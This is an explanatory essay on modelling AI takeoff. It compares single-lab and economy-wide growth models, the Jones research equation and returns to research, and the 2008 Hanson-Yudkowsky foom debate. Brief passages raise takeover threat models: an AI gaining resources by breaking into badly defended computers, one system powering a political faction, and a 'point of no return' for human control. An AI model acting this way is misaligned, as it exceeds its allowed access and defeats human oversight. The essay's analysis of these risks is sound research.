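# Modelling AI takeoff: single firms or whole economies

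## What takes off, and what it means to draw the boundary at a firm or an economy

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or economic growth driven by AI, becomes much faster than before. Most models of takeoff start from recursive self-improvement, which means that AI contributes to the research that makes better AI. AI already contributes to this research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But AI could write most of a lab's code without making the lab's research progress any faster.

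Suppose a lab's models take a week to find a training method that its human staff would have needed three months to find. The next model is better at research and finds the following improvement sooner. Even so, the lab may not be accelerating alone. It runs on chips that one company designs and another manufactures, paid for by customers and investors. Rivals read its papers, study its products and hire its staff. If the lab can't speed up until some of these companies, customers or investors do, or if they speed up along with it, then the takeoff extends beyond the lab.

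In a single-firm model, the boundary is around the lab. Progress inside the lab speeds up further progress, while everything outside stays fixed or changes at a rate the modeller sets in advance. In an economy-wide model, production, investment and research across the whole economy are inside the boundary, so they all change together with AI. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this choice in 2008, and forecasters still disagree about it.

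### Capabilities or output

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "takeoff", which can mean a speed-up either in what AI systems can do or in what the economy produces. The two can happen far apart in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are now outdated, but the 69-year gap between them still shows how much a forecast can depend on which event the forecaster has in mind.

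One kind of takeoff also does not imply the other. The post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, separates the questions of whether AI capabilities will explode, how fast the economy will then grow, and whether the most capable AI will sit with one project or many. In its table of published views, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both expect the explosion, but only Christiano expects many comparably powerful systems. Hanson expects no explosion of capabilities, but he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months.

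In 2018, Christiano also proposed the best-known test of takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the quickest past doubling listed in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years, ending in 1975. He expected a slow takeoff because worse versions of a technology are easier to build and so arrive earlier, and a somewhat worse general AI would already be very valuable.

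The test is awkward because it tracks total output, which can jump even when technical progress is gradual. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to show up in total GDP, and then overtake the rest. A reply to the post works through the case in which total output is the sum of AI output and human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. If each is 1 at that point, the total goes from 2 to 4 in the following year. Four years earlier AI output was close to zero and the total close to 1, so with a little human growth the economy has just completed a four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every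 year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. With human output flat, the total has grown by only about 12 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a more basic objection. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect that the AI capabilities that bring about this point are the same ones that make GDP accelerate, or that the two effects follow after the same delay. To speed up the world economy, firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Meanwhile, a single system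 that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. He compares this to European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850.

Kokotajlo grants that his scenarios are not conclusive and that the point of no return could also come years after GDP accelerates. He would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether AI systems are diverse, whether people are alarmed, whether many projects share the progress, and how strange the world has already become. He admits that these are much harder to measure than output. His objection is strong against using GDP as a warning sign, since GDP may accelerate too late. It has little force for questions about growth, wages or investment. A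 model of one lab can only describe capabilities in any case, because it doesn't include an economy.

### Good's argument and the research equation

Both kinds of takeoff depend on a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its further growth. The classic statement of this idea for AI is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. From this, Good inferred that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes this passage as his starting point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

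The conclusion does not follow, because the premises establish only that each machine can design a better successor, not how much better or how soon. For example, the second machine might be 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. The improvements would never end, but no machine in the series would be more than 22 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

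To say how hard is too hard, they and many others use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology. For AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods, A measures how much capability or work each unit of compute yields. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

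The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one and captures what economists call stepping on toes, which means that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) captures fishing out, which means that people find the easy ideas first. A team of fixed size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year if β were zero, but when β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as the technology advances.

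Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, L^λ / A^β. For this rate to hold steady, the top of the fraction must grow as fast as the bottom, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of A. The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, and this ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency. If r is 0.5, it brings half a doubling, an increase of about 41 per cent.

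So far there is no loop of Good's kind, and with a fixed number of researchers growth can only slow down. The loop appears once AI does the research. Ord sets out the simplest version, in which AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of compute, C. The size of the AI workforce is then C × A, because a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice the work. Putting C × A in place of L turns the equation into

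dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything depends on whether λ is larger or smaller than β, in other words on whether r is above or below one. Each advance enlarges the AI workforce and also uses up some of the easier ideas. Good considered only the enlargement. (Ord himself uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It passes one at exactly the same place as λ/β does, but elsewhere the two numbers usually differ.)

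The table follows three imaginary technologies whose first doubling takes a year.

| r | λ and β | Length of successive doublings, in months | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | Fizzling |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Exponential |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Explosive |

"Fizzling" is a slightly misleading name, because A in the first row keeps rising without limit, roughly as the square of time, while its growth rate falls towards zero. Exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal. In the last row, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and A reaches infinity in the equation after 41 months.

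Nobody expects the real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit will end explosive growth first, and Ord argues that one limit usually arrives early. Improvement comes in rounds, since someone has to train, test and put to use a new model before it can help build its successor. If the time for a round cannot fall towards zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and they cannot reach infinity however large the gain in each. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it plausible that it would then settle into a new exponential at machine speed, and flatten out later.

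The regimes describe how the growth rate changes, not how high it is. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a related quantity, a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. It compares how much a gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how quickly research gets harder. In his basic model, spending more on staff and chips speeds up a lab's progress but doesn't change this number. Fast AI progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, and a lab could pass the threshold well before anyone noticed. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r for AI software above one, with wide uncertainty, but these assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own, though it seems to be getting stronger.

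### Elasticity and complementarity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. If a lab that gets one per cent more chips completes 0.6 per cent more useful experiments, the elasticity of experiments to chips is 0.6.

Elasticities are useful because they multiply along a chain. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes a model 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.5 per cent. The loop from algorithms back to algorithms then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Where several loops run through the same technology, Cunningham and colleagues add up their strengths, and progress accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds one. The research equation is a special case. Existing technology acts on new discoveries with an elasticity of 1−β and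 the AI workforce adds λ, so the sum, 1−β+λ, exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β. A modeller can add loops that run outside the lab in the same way, though the arithmetic gets more complicated once chips or data also accumulate.

Elasticities can change, mainly because of complementarity. Inputs are complements when production requires them together, so the scarcer one limits output. Suppose a lab needs one experimental design and one training run to test each research idea, and can manage a hundred of each per month. If AI then produces a thousand designs a month, the lab still tests only a hundred ideas, so the elasticity of tests to designs has effectively dropped to zero.

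Most cases are less rigid than that. Economists measure the rigidity by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The elasticity is zero in the example of designs and runs. Below one, the inputs are complements. At 0.5, with both inputs equally important at the start, ten times as many designs would raise output 1.8 times, and an unlimited supply of designs would only double it. Above one, a plentiful input can replace a scarce one, so there is no such ceiling. When inputs are complements, a loop can therefore be explosive in its first months and stall later, once it has made one input abundant and another limits output.

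### Three ways a lab depends on the world outside

A single-firm model can include outside changes that would happen whatever the lab does, such as a chip supply that triples every year. It cannot represent changes in the outside world that result from the lab's progress and then affect the lab in turn. Whether the boundary is adequate depends on how strong these outside responses are and whether they come soon enough to matter in the period under study.

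The lab buys chips, electricity, data and people's time. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab can put better software to work almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This is the best argument for the single-firm model. If a software-only explosion finished within a year, the stock of chips would hardly change in that time, and the modeller could reasonably hold it fixed. But if chips and research labour are strong complements, a fixed stock of chips stops the acceleration, and any further speed-up has to include the companies that make chips and build power plants. The modeller can therefore judge how much this dependency matters from the elasticity of substitution between the research AI can do and the inputs the lab must buy.

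The lab also needs money. In one of the models of Cunningham and colleagues, better AI raises output, and output pays for more compute and data, which improve AI further. "Output" can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. A lab that reinvests its own sales may therefore fit inside a single-firm model, as long as it can buy more chips without much affecting their price. The modeller has to bring in the rest of the economy once the lab's orders push up prices across the market, or once it needs more capital than investors can find without faster growth elsewhere. Reinvested revenue can also determine whether progress accelerates. On a scale where a software loop run entirely by AI has strength r, progress at a lab with a software loop of 0.7 would slow down if it relied on that loop alone, but would accelerate if the compute and data bought with its revenue added another 0.4.

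Ideas cross a firm's boundary in both directions. Burtsev notes that labs watch their competitors, reuse software, recruit from the same labour market and share infrastructure. Economists call it a spillover when a gain in one firm raises productivity in another. Two identical labs might each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so that improvements die away in either one alone. If each also passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, the number for the pair is 1.1, and improvements amplify. A single-firm model of either lab would wrongly predict fizzling. In Burtsev's simulations, whose parameters he chose for illustration, a group of closed labs takes 6.1 years to get from broadly competent AI to AI far beyond it. A group of open labs takes 2.8 years, with less research effort and no member above the threshold by itself. Leaks matter even when one lab does pass the threshold alone, because they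 help its rivals keep up. The lab then accelerates, as the single-firm model predicts, but how far ahead it gets depends on how long it can keep its methods secret.

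## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In a series of blog posts in 2008, most of them from November and December, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated mainly how far one lab could pull ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky used "foom" for the outcome he expected, in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. Both agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter more than almost anything before it. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky would put it above 10 per cent.

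### Hanson: growth belongs to whole economies

Hanson began with the historical record. As he reads it, total output grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time and then jumps, with little warning, to a much faster rate. He calls each steady stretch a growth mode. The table gives his rough figures, and the past doubling times come from his 2008 article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

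| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |
| The next mode (forecast) | probably within a century | a week to a month |

Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. The economy now doubles every 15 years, and a jump of either size would shorten that to between three weeks and three months, a little slower than Hanson forecast. He thought the change would take a few years at most, and he did not tie it to any particular invention.

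Two jumps are a small sample. Yudkowsky's deeper objection, in *The Weak Inside View*, was that a trend shouldn't be extrapolated past a change in whatever produces it. Engineers thinking at human speed had made computer chips steadily cheaper, but he argued that this rate was no guide to what engineers a million times faster would do. Hanson himself put the probability that the next jump would break the pattern at between a quarter and a half.

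A jump to a new mode could still happen inside one firm, so Hanson needed a separate argument about who gains from it. *Friendliness Factors* lists conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning one round helps a firm win the next. It shrinks if rivals can copy the leader, or if firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also reach its suppliers. Hanson thought that the transitions to farming and industry had spread gains more evenly than some earlier ones, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every condition and added several, including one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work.

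Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already argued that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. Futurists imagine autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, in the form of space colonies that make everything they need or a single device that can manufacture almost anything, although people owe their wealth to a worldwide division of labour. During the debate Hanson posted extracts from the essay, including a passage on what he called a local singularity, in which a small group outgrows the world. He wrote that progress in the group's field must depend only on advances in that field, which the group can keep producing at will. Progress in that field must also be enough to take over everything else. The first condition is more or less the assumption behind a single-firm model.

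Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a parody of the foom argument. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, a quarter or more of the value of all land in developed countries. Its value comes from how people have organised the city, and nobody fully understands why that works so well. In the parody, brilliant theorists who found out could build a better city on any empty fifty-mile square, sell the land for trillions, spend the money on better theory and still better cities, and finally buy an army. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because there is no such theory to find. Cities work because their inhabitants have got many interdependent details right. He thought minds were similar and would also improve gradually.

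Even so, Hanson found the speed of foom harder to accept than anything else in Yudkowsky's position. In *Stuck In Throat* he summarised the claim as being that an AI goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its abilities every hour. Rival teams could not react in that time, and nobody could copy the leader or sell it anything. If the same progress took several years, all the forces on his list would have time to work. He also doubted whether a single scale of "smarts" could describe systems with very different abilities, and he asked why an AI's creators could not slow its growth as it approached human level.

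### Yudkowsky: a loop that people have never closed

Yudkowsky based his argument on the claim that people in today's firms and cities have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Natural selection produced that brain. People then discovered science and engineering, and each discovery made others easier, but nobody has used these discoveries to rebuild the brain itself.

An AI could be different. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky imagines asking one to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better mind. He reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which an AI rewrites its own thinking. The term is usually used more broadly today.

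He explained the mathematics with a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year collects money at a constant rate, so total earnings after time t are y = m × t. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m × y

Earnings then grow exponentially. In general, closing the loop turns y = f(t) into dy/dt = f(y). If progress is already exponential before the loop is closed, closing it gives dy/dt = e^y, and y reaches infinity in finite time.

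Yudkowsky gave a worked example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose computer speed doubles for every 18 months that chip engineers spend working, and the engineers are themselves simulated people running on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months of calendar time, the third takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series fits into three years. Obstacles would also cause shorter delays, since a problem that takes the engineers ten years of work when they are running 64 times faster than normal would take about eight weeks of calendar time.

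In the same post, Yudkowsky offered a test for telling a strong loop from a weak one, which is to change the output by hand and see whether the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if someone gave the chipmaker Intel's real engineers computers from ten years in the future, the 18-month doubling time would fall to perhaps 17 months. Ten-year-old computers might raise it to 19. The loop was therefore weak, even though Intel used computers to design computers. It was strong for the simulated engineers, because chips 64 times faster would make everything go 64 times faster.

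Hanson objected that this model was too stark because it left out things that even the simplest growth models include. The model is also odd for an argument about one AI, because its calculations work only if the factory robots, the chip buyers and the factory investors all run on the same ever-faster hardware. Yudkowsky's clearest example of a closed loop is therefore a whole economy. He offered it only as an illustration, but it gives much more support to his view of how fast a takeoff could be than to his view of where it would happen.

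Yudkowsky had other arguments for expecting the takeoff to happen within a single project. He argued that AI projects used incompatible designs, so an improvement to one program would be hard to transfer to another, and its benefits would stay with the project that made it. In *Hard Takeoff* he suggested that a slowly improving AI could suddenly multiply its resources by renting more computers or by breaking into others, most of which were idle or badly defended. He expected the real foom to begin once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do, since it could then take over all the work of improving itself.

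Yudkowsky did not think every closed loop leads to runaway improvement. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it speeds itself up once, with no further gains. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. He concluded that a closed loop should either level off or explode, because only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between.

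Yudkowsky's evidence for an intelligence explosion came mostly from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection did not need vastly more time to produce them, so returns to better brain design had apparently not diminished by the time brains reached human level. Hanson answered that a factor of four was far too little to establish this. He also pointed out that an AI able to change its own design would not necessarily know which changes would help.

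### Engelbart, a case for both sides

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what odds an investor should give it, and compared it to a real project. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing computers. By 1968 his team had demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. No group had been better placed to pull ahead of the rest of the world with tools that improve tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

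In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users supplies the small ones over time. Engelbart might not have got much further even if he had seen a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, arguing that most of the work of having an idea happens in parts of the brain that word processors don't help with. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's mental effort went into fighting the typewriter, the 20 per cent gain he expected would be only 2 per cent. A gain that small in creative work adds very little to the next round of improvement. An AI that could improve the hidden part of thinking would not have this problem.

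He also gave a second reason, which was close to Hanson's position. Engelbart's team produced only a small part of the technology it used. If a group creates 1 per cent of the progress it depends on and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall rate of progress rises by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that to get a foom, the group has to bring as much as possible of the process that drives it in-house. In *Total Nano Domination* he extended the point to hardware. A software company still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the grid, and it cannot improve either. A nanotechnology project that could build its own factories from raw materials would be much more dangerous, because it would have "swallowed" its supply chain.

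Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on what a local takeoff would require. Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI would meet the requirement because it could do its own research and perhaps acquire its own factories. Hanson disagreed because he thought the benefits of trade would be hard for anyone to give up.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson doubted the single-firm scenario but was not sceptical about rapid growth. Ten years before the debate, he had written a growth model of an economy with intelligent machines. Its central assumption, as Yudkowsky (2013) describes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is that owners of capital can freely turn computers into skilled workers by running software that does a person's job. The software Hanson had in mind was an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain.

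In an ordinary growth model, firms can build more machines but not more people. As machines accumulate, there are fewer people to use each one, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If a computer can do the work of a person, this limit disappears, because firms can use their output to buy both machines and computer workers, and doubling both doubles output. Growth then depends on yearly output per dollar of capital and the share of output that owners reinvest.

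A simple example, which ignores wear and tear, shows how the doubling time can fall to months. Suppose $100 of computers and machinery produces $20 a year and the owners reinvest half. Capital grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. If the same equipment cost only $10, the growth rate would rise to 100 per cent and capital would double in about eight months. Hanson's estimates of the doubling time for the world economy ranged from a month to a year.

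This account has no leading lab. Anyone who owns computers can put them to work, and growth is fast because the whole economy reinvests. With technology held fixed, growth is exponential, not explosive. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson did allow that a group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough needed for emulation when computers already cost much less than human wages. He expected this to be less of a problem if cheap hardware came last, since emulations would then replace human workers gradually.

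### Why Yudkowsky separates the two kinds of takeoff

The computer workers in Hanson's model are cheaper and more numerous than the people they replace, but they are only about as clever, and none of them designs a cleverer one. For this reason Yudkowsky treats an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up as separate theses. A model with a fixed level of intelligence cannot be used to answer Good's question of whether a better mind can design one that is better still. Yudkowsky called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its present ability to get better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware.

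Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky described three possible worlds by analogy with the reactor.

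With k well below one, an intelligence explosion dies out. Suppose investing w units of effort returns only log(w). An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back about 6.91. If it reinvests those as well, its return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world, a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve less than he did, because he already made the easy discoveries.

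When k is just above one, AI speeds up growth across the economy. No single AI matters much compared with billions of people, and the whole economy contributes more to AI research than any one system contributes to its own improvement. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

With k far above one, the first AI to reach the threshold improves itself very quickly. He added that it must be able to reinvest its gains on a short timescale, without waiting for new chip factories.

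That condition comes from a detail of the Chicago reactor. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to control. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of other atoms. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons emerged. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

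For AI, better software corresponds to the fast neutrons, and chips and factories to the slow ones, so a foom inside one lab has to run on software and the hardware already within its reach. Yudkowsky did not claim to know which case is real. In his paper, he called for others to write down explicit curves for these returns and check them against history, and he allowed that the self-improving agent might be a whole population of AIs.

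### The reactor and the city as analogies

Over a decade, the "keyhole" between fizzling and exploding that Yudkowsky thought almost impossible to hit is quite wide in the research equation, though the reactor makes it look dangerously narrow. Growth is exactly exponential only if r is exactly one, but when r is close to one, growth is hard to tell from exponential over that period. For example, if λ = 0.55 and β = 0.5, r is 1.1 and growth is explosive. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, each later one takes 97 per cent as long as the one before. The eleventh still takes more than eight months, and the equation does not reach infinity for 29 years. If r is 0.9 instead, the eleventh doubling takes 17 months.

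Another weakness of the analogy is that a reactor's k depends on how the uranium is arranged and an operator can hold it steady, whereas in research k can drift as the easy ideas run out or one input becomes scarce. Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing from the analogy. His case depends on how large the returns are, which can't be inferred from a reactor.

Hanson's city analogy has the opposite fault of making improvement look slower than it needs to be. An AI lab can copy its software, test a change on the copy, and discard it the same day, within the limits of its computing budget. A planner can't do this with New York. Cities also contain millions of people who have their own plans and resist change, which isn't a problem when a lab replaces parts of a program.

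Hanson, however, was largely right about the importance of detail, in a way that neither man foresaw. Modern AI systems contain billions of adjustable numbers, which a training process sets by trial and correction on enormous amounts of data. No one discovered a compact theory of the mind and programmed it into them. Training takes months instead of centuries, so the details no longer have to accumulate slowly. But for language models, most of the data is text that millions of people wrote, so the large community that Hanson thought essential did supply the small insights, though in advance and mostly without knowing it.

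### What deep learning settled

Yudkowsky's forecast is easier to test than most because *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* lists the outcomes his theory allowed and those it ruled out. He ruled out a world of many specialised AIs that trade skills with one another and match a human being only as a group. He attributed this picture to Hanson, but said he might have misunderstood him. He thought a machine that could do biology research but nothing else would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

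Yudkowsky was right that one AI system could do many kinds of work. The same language model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Hanson had suggested in *Dreams of Autarky* that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build one program that could pass for a human in conversation. A single chatbot can now do that. He had also expected brain emulations to arrive before AI that people built directly, and they have not.

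The other part of Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff has held up poorly. He wrote that AI programs could hardly share what they had learned, and that developers never bought ready-made knowledge to put into a new system. Today developers routinely download a trained model and adapt it, or use one model's answers to train another. The barrier he described has largely gone, though how much this helps rivals catch up with a leading lab is a separate question.

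Developments in hardware have also supported Hanson's view. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one. That may still be true of some undiscovered design, but the designs found so far have needed data centres full of specialised chips, which the leading labs mostly get from other companies. By Yudkowsky's own standard, these labs are a long way from absorbing their supply chains. When the two men discussed foom, they both had in mind a small team with a deep insight, but the leading labs are now firms with thousands of employees and very large costs.

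The two also argued about Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to give a computer common sense by having people type in facts. Hanson defended it in *I Heart Cyc*, arguing that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little and that clever design mattered less than most researchers thought. Yudkowsky called the project hopeless, because storing a sentence doesn't give a machine knowledge if the machine can do nothing with it. Both had a point. Language models became capable partly by absorbing a huge amount of content, as Hanson's view would suggest, but they did so by learning, and hand-typed facts played almost no part.

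Later exchanges changed neither man's mind. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed the best human players within days. Yudkowsky wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that events had turned out more extreme than his own position, because a simple design had overtaken centuries of human play and its makers had not needed to buy specialised modules from anyone. Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that he doubted this one was close to the last that general AI would need. Both comments have held up only in part. Go is a poor guide to AI research because it has fixed rules and an automatic score, while AI experiments are expensive and it is often unclear what counts as success. But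 very general systems have needed fewer further tools than Hanson's reply implied. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still argued in *AI Risk, Again* that a local foom needs several unlikely things to happen together.

Continuous progress is the hardest piece of evidence to score. No general system has gone from far below human ability to far above it within a week. Human researchers brought AI up to human level, and past it in places, with each generation of models somewhat better than the last. Yudkowsky's list included a route like this up to average human ability, but he called it unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

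This does not refute Yudkowsky, because he expected the foom to start only when AI could do AI research as well as people. Before that point, his theory and Hanson's both predict that humans will do most of the work. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think fully recursive systems existed yet but had warned that they could come before most institutions were ready. Anthropic already uses AI to write most of its code, so Yudkowsky's condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2008. One could apply his Intel test to such a lab by giving its researchers a much better model, keeping their chips the same, and measuring how much sooner they produce the next improvement.

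## The software loop inside one AI lab

Yudkowsky thought that a takeoff inside one lab would have to run mainly on software, because new chips and factories take too long to arrive. The modern single-firm model starts from the same idea and assumes that the lab has a fixed stock of chips, AI systems do all of its research, and only the software improves. A real lab would keep buying chips, but modellers hold the stock fixed to test whether software alone could sustain an acceleration.

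### Better software as a larger workforce

With a fixed stock of chips, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers each time software efficiency doubles, but each doubling is harder to find than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the lab has two such AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. If the number of papers triples each time instead, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half. The workforce doubles at every step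 in both cases, so progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

The research equation gives the same condition. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes

2^(β−λ)

times as long as the last. This number is below one exactly when λ is greater than β, and so when r is above one.

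If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93 per cent, of the time of the one before. The infinite series of doublings therefore takes 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first doubling. If the first takes a month, the equation reaches infinity after about 15 months. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the equation never reaches infinity.

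The two labs look more alike at first than this contrast suggests, because both make very fast progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If the initial doubling takes one month in each lab, the first lab completes all ten in seven and a half months and the second in fourteen.

For a given r, the acceleration can also be sharp or gentle depending on λ, because each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson draw their curves with λ equal to one, which means that researchers never get in each other's way. If r is 3, each doubling then takes 63 per cent as long as the last. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it takes 79 per cent as long. They expect AIs doing research to duplicate less work than human researchers do, because a lab can copy an AI along with everything it has learned.

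### Estimates of r

A modeller can estimate r before AI does all the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every twelve months, r is about 1.3.

Both growth rates are hard to measure. For language models, Eth and Davidson use the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They estimate that the efficiency of both training and running models doubles about every six months. To measure research effort in image recognition, Epoch AI counted the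 people who published papers in the field, but this count doesn't reflect any change in how good those people were.

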